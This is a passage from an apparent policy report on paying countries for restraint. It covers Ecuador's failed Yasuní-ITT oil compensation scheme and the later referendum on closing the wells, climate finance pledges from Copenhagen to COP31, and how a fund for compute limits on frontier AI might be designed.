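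President Rafael Correa announced the offer at the UN General Assembly. Under the terms given in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*, Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, in the ground indefinitely, and other countries would contribute at least $3.6 billion. Leaving oil in the ground requires little new equipment, so almost the whole price was compensation for forgone income. This makes the case an unusually direct test of whether donors will pay such compensation.

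### How Ecuador set the price

The Government of Ecuador estimated that it would give up more than $7.2 billion in income. It asked for half of that amount and would forgo the rest as its own contribution.

The estimate works out at about $8.50 a barrel, far below what the oil would have sold for. At $70 a barrel, 846 million barrels would fetch $59 billion, though refiners pay less for heavy crude like this. The state would also have had to pay for wells and pipelines first, and wait decades for some of the income. At 6 per cent interest, a dollar due in twenty years is worth 31 cents today.

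Ecuador's forgone income is the oil price minus the cost of extraction and transport, so it rises proportionally faster than the price. If those costs are $30 a barrel, Ecuador would earn $30 a barrel when oil sells for $60 and $60 when it sells for $90. A 50 per cent rise in the price therefore doubles the income lost.

The actual oil price moved much more than that. It neared $150 a barrel in mid-2008, fell below $40 by the end of the year, and was above $100 for most of 2011 to 2013. Ecuador's request hardly changed. CuencaHighLife's *Effort to protect Ecuador’s rain forest from oil exploration* reported it as $350 million a year for ten years, or $3.5 billion, and it was later $3.6 billion over about thirteen years. By August 2013 Correa valued the oil at about $18 billion. Donors could therefore have kept it in the ground for much less than half its value, and Ecuador had less and less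 reason to keep the offer open.

Spreading the $3.6 billion over thirteen years reduced its value further. Payments of $277 million a year, discounted at 6 per cent, would have been worth about $2.5 billion at the outset. If the $7.2 billion estimate was already discounted for the delay in receiving oil income, as such estimates usually are, donors would have covered about a third of Ecuador's loss.

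A payment of half the oil income could satisfy the participation constraint only if Ecuador valued an undrilled park at least as much as the other half. Many Ecuadorians probably did, but the finance ministry, which needed money for schools and roads, had more reason to doubt that the park was worth that much.

### What the certificates guaranteed

Ecuador and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) signed the agreement for a trust fund on 3 August 2010. UNDP would hold the money, and a committee with members from the government, donor countries and civil society would decide how to spend it. The capital would go into renewable energy. Earnings from those investments would pay for managing a million hectares of forest, and for health, education and research.

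Donors wanted to know what would happen if Ecuador took the money and later drilled. UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, the contract each donor would sign, required Ecuador to issue the donor a Yasuní Guarantee Certificate for the amount of its contribution within 30 days of learning that the money had arrived. The certificate earned no interest and had no expiry date. If Ecuador began prospecting in the fields, UNDP would close the fund, and Ecuador would owe each certificate holder the face value. Contributors below a minimum amount could claim only a share of the fund's uncommitted money.

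This was a weak guarantee. A government that held $100 million for ten years at 5 per cent would earn $63 million in interest and could then return the original sum. Even a full refund might not have deterred drilling. If donors had paid the whole $3.6 billion, Ecuador could have repaid it and still gained $3.6 billion by extracting oil worth $7.2 billion. The refund also depended on a government that had defaulted on about $3 billion of foreign bonds two years earlier.

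Each certificate also stated a quantity of carbon dioxide. Ecuador calculated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes, and the fund would accept contributions until its certificates added up to that amount. The contract converted dollars into tonnes at the current price of European Union emission allowances. At about $19 a tonne, the price when the fund opened, donors would have needed to pay $7.7 billion to reach the limit. At $6, the price three years later, $2.4 billion would have been enough, less than Ecuador was asking for. Ecuador's loss from leaving the oil in the ground depended on the price of oil, which stayed high while the carbon price fell.

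The European Union never let companies use the certificates to meet their emissions obligations, so few businesses had a reason to buy them. Leakage was also a problem, as in the forest schemes. The world burns 846 million barrels in about ten days, and other producers could have replaced some of Ecuador's oil, in which case the true saving would have been less than 407 million tonnes.

### Why the money did not come

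Ecuador needed $100 million by 30 December 2011 for the scheme to continue. It announced that it had raised about $116 million, but much of that was an Italian debt cancellation and German aid to the park, neither of which went into the trust fund. Accounts certified by UNDP (2013) show that the fund's capital window held $5.85 million at the end of 2012. Fees and other running costs had used up $666,000, about a tenth of what had come in, and projects had received nothing. When Correa ended the scheme on 15 August 2013, total deposits had reportedly reached about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the overall target.

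Correa said the world had failed Ecuador, and he blamed rich countries. He had a moral argument, since those countries had caused most of the warming and Ecuador was offering to bear half the cost of a global benefit. But no treaty obliged them to pay. The Climate Convention requires its parties to give "full consideration" to countries that depend on income from fossil fuels, but it does not provide compensation for oil those countries leave unsold.

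Germany was the most promising large donor, because its parliament had backed the idea in 2008. In September 2010 its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute, partly because other oil producers might make the same demand. His fear was reasonable, since Saudi Arabia had long sought compensation in the climate talks for lost oil sales. At Ecuador's price of about $4.25 a barrel, paying to leave a tenth of the world's proven reserves in the ground would have cost around $600 billion. The scheme's supporters wanted it to set an example, and Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) described the agreement as precedent-setting. Ecuador proposed limiting similar deals to developing countries with oil under highly biodiverse tropical forest. Donors had settled a similar worry in 1990 by writing limits into the Montreal Protocol, and Germany could have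 tried the same.

Donors also doubted that Ecuador meant to keep its promise. In 2007 Petroecuador, the state oil company, signed a memorandum with Chinese, Brazilian and Chilean state companies about developing the fields. In January 2010 Correa called the draft terms of the trust fund an affront to sovereignty and threatened to start drilling, and his foreign minister resigned. In 2014 the Guardian reported on a document that appeared to show that Ecuadorian officials negotiating a Chinese loan in 2009 had offered to help Chinese companies explore the area.

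These plans do not prove that Ecuador was acting in bad faith. It had said openly that it would drill if the money did not come, and without that possibility donors would have had nothing to pay for. As in Harstad's hostage model, the owner had a reason to maintain the threat because it gave buyers a reason to pay. But donors could not tell whether the government was preparing in case the offer failed or hoping that it would fail, and with such a weak refund guarantee, they had good reason to wait.

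The financial crisis is the least convincing explanation. European budgets were under severe strain, which may well have reduced some contributions. But some governments still had money for the environment and spent it elsewhere. Donors agreed to contribute $400 million to the Multilateral Fund for 2009 to 2011, about as much as in the previous round, and Norway offered Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010.

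The size of the request also mattered. Ecuador wanted $277 million a year for one oil deposit, about twice what donors were contributing to the Multilateral Fund for all developing countries. No formula set each donor's share, so donors could easily free-ride. Germany's refusal was especially damaging because it removed the donor most likely to persuade others. The episode is strong evidence that donors would not pay this price on these terms. It does not show whether full payment would have kept the oil in the ground, because Ecuador never received it.

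### Drilling and the vote to stop

In October 2013 Ecuador's National Assembly declared that drilling in the park was in the national interest, and production began in 2016. By 2023 the state had spent about $2 billion on the fields, which oil officials call Block 43. They were producing about 55,000 barrels a day and bringing in about $1.2 billion a year, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026). Three years of that income would equal the full amount Ecuador had requested from donors.

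Yasunidos, a campaign group formed after the offer collapsed, spent ten years trying to get a public vote on whether to keep the oil in the ground. On 20 August 2023, 58.91 per cent of voters chose to keep it there. The vote committed Ecuador to doing so without any promise of foreign payment, whereas Correa's government had asked for $3.6 billion.

The Constitutional Court had ruled that the government would have a year to stop production if the vote passed. President Daniel Noboa took office that November. He soon suggested a moratorium on the closure because the state needed money for security while it fought drug gangs, BNamericas' *Ecuador's president could postpone decision to close ITT oil block* reported. Officials shut the first of 247 wells on 28 August 2024, three days before the deadline.

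The government says that closing the block safely takes much longer than a year. CEVP Yasuní-ITT's *Informe sobre impactos, puntos de atención y acciones ejecutadas* (2024), the report of the committee responsible for the closure, set out a schedule for production to decline over five years and five months. In a 2025 court filing, Pedro Bermeo Guarderas, a member of Yasunidos, objected that this schedule confuses stopping a well with plugging it permanently. Operators can stop a well in minutes by closing its valves, but plugging it takes about two weeks and needs a rig. The court's one-year limit applied to stopping production, which Petroecuador had told the court in May 2023 would take four months.

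An unplanned shutdown in June 2024 supports his argument. Pumping through an oil pipeline stopped because a river threatened to undermine the line. Output from Block 43 fell from 51,465 barrels a day to 7,590 in a week, and was back at 50,860 by 9 July. This shows that most of the oil can stop flowing quickly, though a temporary stop does not settle how to dismantle an oil field safely.

Output has fallen by about 30 per cent since the vote. The figures for 2023 and 2024 below come from Bermeo Guarderas, who took them from Petroecuador's reports.

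| Period | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| August 2023, the month of the vote | 57,280 |
| 2024, average | 48,240 |
| 2025, average | 41,000–44,000 |
| June 2026 | close to 40,000 |

The range for 2025 reflects two slightly different figures, one monthly and one daily, in a report by Human Rights Watch (2026). The last row comes from Richani (2026), *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*. Output from oil fields normally declines with age, so not all of the fall is progress towards closure.

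### Courts and closed wells

In a judgment completed in September 2024 and delivered in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane by allowing oil operations around their protected zone without properly assessing the risks. Roads built for the oil industry had also let in loggers and hunters, who might bring disease or violence. The court ordered Ecuador to carry out the referendum result and prohibit oil extraction in Block 43. It also required Ecuador to create a commission to monitor the peoples' movements. Human Rights Watch reports that Ecuador missed the September 2025 deadline for doing so.

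Estimates of how many wells have closed vary, but all are low. Petroecuador said it closed ten in 2024, cutting output by 10,000 barrels a day, and planned to close 48 more in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025). The government counted only five closures in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In March 2026 the total was still only "a handful". Even ten would be about 4 per cent of the wells, though by Petroecuador's figure closing them would account for more than half of the fall in output since the vote.

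Petroecuador may even be adding wells in the block. In October 2026 El Comercio's *10 nuevos pozos petroleros en Ecuador aportan 19 521 barriles diarios* (2026) listed a new well called Ishpingo B-053, and the closure committee's report includes a platform named Ishpingo B among the block's installations. Noboa's government first postponed the closure to 2029, and a plan it submitted to the Constitutional Court would extend the work to 2034, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026). An electoral court has also fined two members of Yasunidos about $18,000 over the group's campaign accounts, which the members say were off by 39 cents.

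The referendum legally committed Ecuador to close the wells, which foreign donors had declined to pay for. But it did not replace the oil income, and the officials who had to close the wells were also responsible for the budget. Foreign donors could still help by paying in installments as wells close, since inspectors can count wells and check production much more easily than they can forecast deforestation.

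Leaving the oil in the ground would cost Ecuador more now, however, than it would have in 2007. Ecuador had not yet built the wells then, so giving up the oil would also have saved the cost of building them. Now that it has spent that money, it loses more on each barrel it leaves in the ground, much as a country would give up more by leaving finished AI data centres idle than by never building them. Closing the field would also cost about $467 million, based on Petroecuador's 2023 estimates for plugging wells, removing equipment and replanting the forest.

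## 2009–2026: climate finance pledges

In December 2009, nine months before Germany refused to pay for Yasuní, developed countries pledged at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. That was about 750 times what donors were contributing to the Multilateral Fund each year.

### The promise in Copenhagen

Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only developed countries' emissions. The United States wanted China, India and other large developing countries to limit theirs too, and to let outsiders check the results. In the last days of the conference, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered to support the $100 billion goal if they did both. The goal therefore applied "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation", in the OECD's wording. But no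 country's share of the money depended on a particular emissions cut, and no formula set what each donor owed.

The promise was just as vague about the money. It would come from many sources, public and private, according to Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations’ needs*. The word "mobilise" let donors count private investment that their own spending had attracted. The text did not specify whether loans counted in full or whether the money had to be on top of existing aid. The Copenhagen text used the phrase "new and additional" in its general call for funding and in a separate promise of about $30 billion for 2010 to 2012, but not in its sentence on the $100 billion. Governments formally adopted the $100 billion goal in Cancún in 2010 and later extended it to 2025.

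### Two years late

The OECD has tracked progress toward the goal since 2015 at the donors' request. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* adds together public finance that developed countries provide directly, their share of what development banks and climate funds provide, export credits, and the private finance that public money attracts.

| Year | Total, in billions of dollars |
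|---|---|
| 2013 | 52.2 |
| 2014 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | not available |
| 2016 | 58.6 |
| 2017 | 71.2 |
| 2018 | 78.3 |
| 2019 | 79.6 |
| 2020 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 |

The figures up to 2019 come from an earlier edition of the OECD's series, which later editions revised slightly. In 2015, the OECD also changed how it measures private finance, so the first two totals are not directly comparable with the rest. Figures for 2025 will not be available before 2027.

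Donors reached the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. They fell short by a total of $27 billion over 2020 and 2021, then exceeded the goal by a total of $85 billion over the next three years. Public finance alone was $91.6 billion in 2022 and first passed $100 billion in 2023, so donors would have met a goal limited to public money three years late.

Climate finance rose by $26.3 billion in 2022, the largest increase on record, according to Eco-Business' *Rich countries met US$100 billion climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*. Center for Global Development's *$100 Billion of Climate Finance Provided* estimates that at least a third of climate finance came from existing development budgets. If a donor funds a solar plant instead of a clinic, climate finance rises but total aid does not. A recipient government that valued the clinic as highly gains nothing, so the switch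 does not help meet its participation constraint.

### Counting one loan

Loans make up 73 per cent of public climate finance, according to Centre for Science and Environment's *The $100 Billion Climate Finance Promise*. Donors usually report a loan at its face value, although the borrower has to pay it back. The alternative is to count only the part that amounts to a gift, called the grant element:

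grant element = 1 − present value of repayments ÷ face value.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which converts future repayments into today's money. Suppose a donor lends a lower-middle-income country $100 million for a solar plant. The country pays 1 per cent interest a year and repays the whole sum after twenty years.

| Method | Present value of repayments | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
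| Face value | not calculated | $100 million |
| Grant element at 7 per cent, the OECD's aid rate for such countries | $36.4 million | $63.6 million |
| Grant element at 4 per cent, the donor's own borrowing cost of 3 per cent plus 1 per cent for the risk of default | $59.2 million | $40.8 million |

*Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), written for the charity Oxfam, uses the method in the last row. It puts the average grant element of Japan's low-interest climate loans in 2024 at 41.9 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent by the OECD's method. For the World Bank's main lending arm, the figure was slightly below zero, meaning the bank could expect a small profit on its loans.

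Kowalzig and colleagues then reduce the amount for projects that are only partly about the climate. If the $100 million loan paid for a road with some flood protection, a donor might report 30 to 100 per cent of it as climate finance. Oxfam would count 30 to 50 per cent of the $40.8 million, or $12 million to $20 million.

With these adjustments, Oxfam puts donors' real effort in 2024 at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion, at most a third of the OECD's total. Its estimate for 2023 was $31 billion to $42.5 billion. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report*, which used a slightly different method, gave $28 billion to $35 billion for 2022. Kowalzig and colleagues do not accuse the OECD of miscounting, since donors never agreed to report only the gift. Oxfam's method is also strict in places, counting guarantees as zero even though a donor that guarantees a loan has to pay if the borrower defaults.

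Neither method measures the loan's value to the borrower, which is what matters for the participation constraint. If the country would otherwise have had to borrow at 10 per cent, the repayments in the example would be worth only $23.4 million to it, so the loan would be worth $76.6 million to it while still costing the donor $40.8 million. Cheap loans can therefore be an efficient side payment for a country with poor credit. They are worth much less to a country that can already borrow cheaply, and in either case they add to the borrower's debt.

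The OECD also counts most finance when a donor commits it, which may be years before the donor pays. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched commitments with payments and traced $60.4 billion paid in 2024, against the $101.6 billion of public finance that the OECD reported. Of the roughly $41 billion gap, about $12 billion did not appear in the providers' own project records, so the researchers could not trace it. The other $29 billion is the amount by which new commitments exceeded payments, and the researchers expect donors to pay about half of that later.

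The poorest countries received little by any of these counts. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion of the 2024 total, down from $11.1 billion in 2022, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar projects and local grids in developing countries.

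### The Baku goal

In November 2024, at their conference in Baku, governments agreed a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to raise finance from all sources to at least $1.3 trillion a year, but this larger figure does not commit any particular government to pay. According to NRDC's *International Climate Finance Goals Tracker*, it comes from an expert group's estimate of what developing countries other than China need.

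The $300 billion goal repeats several of Copenhagen's omissions. Climate Funds Update (2026) points out that the decision does not specify how much must be public money, set interim targets, or mention adequate or predictable finance. Donors had accepted the word "predictable" for the ozone fund in 1990, when the sums were much smaller.

The increase is also smaller than it looks. Developing countries are shareholders in the development banks, and the OECD's count for the old goal leaves out the share of the banks' lending that it attributes to them. The new goal includes all of the banks' lending. The excluded share was $20.8 billion in 2024, so the total that year was already about $157 billion on the new basis. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $229 billion bought in 2024, and the real increase over eleven years would be about 45 per cent.

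Hindustan Times reports that developing countries had put their needs at $600 billion a year or more, and that India was among those that called the result "too little, too late". India's delegate objected from the floor just after the conference's president declared the decision adopted, and called the decision an optical illusion. She complained, among other things, that the text blurred developed countries' duty to pay by drawing money from so many sources.

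Donors wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute too, but the decision only encouraged developing countries to do so voluntarily. It is still unclear whether such contributions would count towards the $300 billion.

Two years later, few donors have said how they will meet the goal. Most of their multi-year pledges ran out in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that by November 2026 only five countries had made new ones, and Britain was the only major donor among them. Together these pledges provide less than $12 billion a year in public money, down from about $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still spend money they have not pledged, so payments will probably fall by much less than pledges. But Rivera and colleagues found that 64 per cent of governments' direct climate finance in 2024 came from countries that have since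 cut their aid budgets or plan to.

### The Green Climate Fund

Governments created the Green Climate Fund in Cancún to channel part of the promised money. Developed and developing countries each hold half of the 24 seats on its board. Like the Global Environment Facility, the fund relies on voluntary pledges, so it cannot collect money a donor decides not to pay. The United States has been the clearest example of a donor not paying what it pledged.

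| Round of pledges | All donors | United States pledged | United States paid | United States cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about $10.3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2019 | about $10 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 2023 | about $12.8 billion | $3 billion | nothing | $3 billion |

Barack Obama's administration paid the first $1 billion. Donald Trump stopped payments in his first term, and Joe Biden's administration paid the second $1 billion in 2023. Trump cancelled the remaining $4 billion in 2025, so the United States has paid a third of what it pledged. Without the US pledge, the 2023 round comes to about $9.8 billion, slightly less than donors pledged in 2014.

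For climate finance as a whole, the cancellation matters less than the wider cuts in aid. Spread over four years, the cancelled $4 billion is less than 1 per cent of the OECD's 2024 total. In its *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), Oxfam put public climate finance at $95.3 billion in 2022 and expected planned aid cuts to reduce it to $73–79 billion in 2025. American policy contributed to that fall, but European governments have cut aid too. Gabbatiss's interviewees blamed wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right.

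### Paying for loss and damage

Small island states had asked since the early 1990s for money to deal with climate damage that they could not prevent. Rich countries resisted because they feared claims for compensation. In the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, governments stated that the agreement's article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability. They agreed in 2022 to create a fund for such damage, but contributions are voluntary.

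The fund set aside $250 million for its first round of grants. By November 2026 it had received 176 requests from 119 countries for a total of about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That is about eleven times the amount set aside and more than three times the roughly $800 million that donors had pledged by late 2025, not all of which they had paid.

Unlike with the ozone fund's grants, a country does not have to cut anything to receive this money. It could still be a side payment if it persuades vulnerable states to support an agreement. But those states produce few emissions and already want other countries to cut theirs, so they have little to offer donors in return except votes and moral authority.

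### No new sum in Antalya

The Antalya summit of November 2026 produced a timetable for discussing finance. Governments will hold workshops and exchange written views over two years, and review the work in November 2027 and November 2028. According to Libnanews, the decision creates no new fund and adds no money for adapting to the effects of climate change.

Developing countries wanted the programme to concentrate on Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide finance, but they got a broader programme that includes the article. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, considered the result largely procedural, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The summit also brought in about $50 million for the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026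 to 2029.

A dispute over adaptation finance shows why pledges need clear definitions. A year before the Antalya summit, governments agreed to triple adaptation finance by 2035 without setting a baseline. Tripling the 2024 level of $34.7 billion would give $104 billion. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the summit's main text set a target of at least $120 billion a year, but the final draft dropped it. The summit ended without a baseline or an agreed way to track progress.

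Countries at COP31 did not adopt the main text, the Antalya Pact. Finance was one of the disputes, but the countries that blocked the pact mainly objected on other grounds. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that promoted carbon capture and did not mention fossil fuels. Sources in the Turkish hosts' team said instead that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then raised objections about trade. On either account, more climate finance would not have been enough to save the pact.

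### What the pledges bought

Finance was part of the bargain behind the 2015 Paris Agreement. Developing countries secured a legal duty on developed countries to provide it, and the accompanying decision extended the $100 billion goal to 2025. Some governments might well have refused to sign an agreement that offered them nothing. Many developing countries also made part of their national pledges conditional on support. According to The Straits Times' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*, developing countries still argue that they cannot accept more ambitious deals unless rich countries deliver the finance.

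But joining the Paris Agreement requires very little of a country. Each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it, so even a small or doubtful payment could satisfy the participation constraint. The order of events in 2009 is also evidence that money did not buy the largest commitments. China and India both announced targets for slowing their emissions growth in the weeks before Copenhagen, so Clinton's offer cannot have caused them.

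No recipient left the Paris Agreement in protest when Trump stopped paying the Green Climate Fund in 2017, or when donors missed the 2020 deadline. This suggests that the money was not essential to keeping them in. They may have stayed to keep their claim on later payments, but the simpler explanation is that membership required little of them. The Paris Agreement is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to bring countries into an agreement with binding limits on frontier AI.

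The money probably affected what countries built more than whether they joined. *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes billions of dollars spent on railways in Asia and solar projects in Africa. Some of these projects would have gone ahead anyway, and the published totals can't show how many.

### Did the missed deadline damage trust?

Legendre and Perry (2024) wrote in *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* that the delay had eroded trust in the climate talks. Negotiators often make the same claim, and most of the evidence for it consists of such statements. The claim is plausible, but negotiators asking for more money have reason to make it whether or not it is true. Governments' later actions are better evidence, but that evidence is mixed.

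A week before the 2021 Glasgow conference, the British hosts published a donors' plan confirming that the pledged $100 billion would be late, according to Carbon Brief's *Why climate finance flows are falling short of $100bn pledge*. India still promised at the conference to reach net-zero emissions by 2070, a target it had never accepted before, and called for $1 trillion in finance from developed countries. The missed deadline did not stop India from making a new commitment, though it may have increased the amount India requested.

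The clearest changes have been in how governments bargain over money. Developing countries now press for baselines, tracking and a separate discussion of what donors owe. In Baku, donors agreed to a larger total without specifying their own share. The shortfall probably contributed to both changes, as did developing countries' growing needs and donors' wish to have China pay.

Researchers would find it hard to separate these causes. The $100 billion was a collective promise that never assigned any country a sum, so nobody can say how much each one failed to receive. That makes it hard to test whether countries that donors had treated well made stronger climate pledges afterwards than countries that donors had let down.

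## 2023–2026: proposals for an AI or compute fund

The United Nations has proposed an AI fund that would help developing countries pay for computers, data and training without requiring them to limit anything in return. Like the $100 billion climate goal, the proposal doesn't set each donor's share. Some researchers have separately suggested tying AI's benefits to safety rules. A fund that paid countries for restraint could copy many features of the environmental schemes, though some would need to be redesigned.

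### The UN's Global Fund for AI

The idea of a global AI fund came from the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts that began advising Secretary-General António Guterres in October 2023. In September 2024 the body recommended the fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* to "put a floor under the AI divide". According to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, the fund would help provide models, computing power and training. Wendy Hall, a member of the body, warned that without such a fund the world risked repeating what had happened with climate change.

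Governments did not create the fund. That month they adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Guterres for ways to finance AI in developing countries through voluntary contributions. The United Nations page tracking this request, *Objective 5.9*, lists it as completed, but only because Guterres delivered a report.

The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropies. The money would go first to countries with unreliable electricity and internet, few trained staff and usually no national AI strategy. It would help some of them reach a basic level of AI capacity in two to four years. Ninety-two countries count as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states, so an even split of $3 billion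 would give each about $33 million.

Grants could depend on results, as in the Multilateral Fund's tranche agreements, but here the results are gains in AI capacity. A country might have to write a national strategy or train a set number of specialists. Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, with those that train large models at the top. Helping a country reach the top tier would therefore count as success, even though it would work against an agreement limiting frontier AI.

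In February 2026 Guterres set the fund a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). In July he promised that recommendations for the fund would come soon (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related training network. He was still calling for the fund in September (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*). No donor appears to have pledged money by December 2026.

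The United States is unlikely to be the first country to support a fund. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump could in principle support a fund for computers and training, since it would not control AI. A fund that paid countries to accept limits would be much closer to what he rejected.

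### Other money for AI

Some money for AI in developing countries is already available elsewhere. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. They aim to coordinate $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries and reaching 20 by the end of 2027, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*. The partners say governments, development banks and investors already have the capital and lack only a shared focus, so much of the $10 billion may not be new money.

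The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later, it was using more than 10 per cent of that money, an official said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The country provides the money through its export finance office, which can lend to governments that buy from Emirati companies.

Offers like these would raise the amount a treaty fund has to pay to get countries to limit AI. Suppose a country needs one data centre and can get $30 million towards it from a donor that asks for no limits on AI. If the treaty fund offers $50 million for the same data centre, the country gains only $20 million more by joining than by staying out.

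### Benefits in return for safety rules

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest proposal to an environmental side payment. Leading AI countries and companies could share the means of building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; or part of the profits or tax revenue. The paper suggests that tying these benefits to compliance with safety protocols could draw countries into international agreements. Wasil and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2024, based on the help that nuclear and chemical weapons agencies give their members.

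| Proposal | Size | Who pays | What recipients get | What they do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | Governments, philanthropies and perhaps companies, all voluntarily | Grants, computing power, data and training | Build AI capacity |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Governments, development banks and investors | Finance for AI projects | Prepare projects that investors will finance |
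| United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | The Emirates | Export finance, including loans | Buy from Emirati companies |
| Benefits tied to safety | Depends on the option | Leading AI countries and companies | Chips and data, access to models, or money | Follow safety protocols |

Only the last proposal could be a payment for restraint. The others are development aid or trade finance, and any conditions on them are unrelated to limiting AI.

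Treaty proposals describe the limits that such a payment might buy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes mandatory audits of models, security and management for developers who exceed a threshold of training compute. It would also let a network of national AI safety institutes pause projects that are too risky. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that would set a firm cap on training compute.

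Finke expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, and to press countries outside the treaty to join. A fund could support that pressure by offering those countries money. Its designers would have to decide what to pay for, how to check compliance and who should contribute.

### A formula for costs

The Multilateral Fund's list of eligible costs would be a good model for funding inspection under an AI agreement. A country that joined might need to register its chips, meter its data centres, train inspectors and control imports. It could bill the AI fund for all of these, and a ceiling per chip could limit claims, as the ceiling per kilogram does for refrigerants.

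Lost income would be harder to settle. A data centre can keep operating after its owner gives up frontier training, because the same chips can serve other customers. The country's loss is therefore roughly

inspection costs + (income from frontier training − income from the best permitted use).

Suppose a data centre could earn $200 million a year from frontier training or $180 million from other customers. Meters and security cost $6 million to install and $2 million a year to run. Over three years, they would cost $12 million, and switching to other customers would lose the data centre $60 million in income. Under its 1992 list, the Multilateral Fund would have paid only the $12 million. The later rules for HFC producers offer a precedent for covering the lost income too, but the fund would struggle to check what a frontier developer would have paid.

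A fund that covered lost income would also need a cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's, or investors might build data centres to claim money for restricting them. Finke notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct, so an AI fund might have to fix its date before negotiations began.

The cost of a compute limit would also change over time. A tonne of CFC-11 does much the same damage every year, whereas better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10^25 operations would allow what had initially taken 8 × 10^25. To prevent that, the parties would have to cut the cap by seven-eighths, which would increase recipients' losses. The Multilateral Fund could promise China a fixed sum over ten years, but an AI fund would have to reconsider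 how much it pays whenever the cap changed.

### A contingency clause

Recipients would probably want a clause like the Montreal Protocol's, so that donors could not collect their promises and then stop paying.

But such a clause is more dangerous when a single breach can do lasting harm. A country that returned to CFCs because donors had defaulted would release some extra gas but could stop later, whereas a country that trained a forbidden model could not take back every copy once the model had spread. Even a temporary pause in enforcement, like the Montreal Protocol's, might last long enough for a large training run.

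A safer clause would keep the cap in force and protect recipients financially. Donors could deposit a year's payments in a trust account in advance, and recipients would continue to receive payments from it if the donors defaulted. This would give recipients time to find another donor, or to give notice and leave the agreement. The advance payments in the 1911 seal treaty served a similar purpose.

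### Tranches against compute limits

The Multilateral Fund's tranche agreements are a better model for a compute fund, because compute is much easier to count than avoided deforestation. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A compute fund could set a limit, have an independent body check that it was met, and then release the money.

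However, counting chips does not show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. Most proposals therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model.

Scholefield and colleagues compare thresholds from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI, and legislation. The table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold, assuming each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed.

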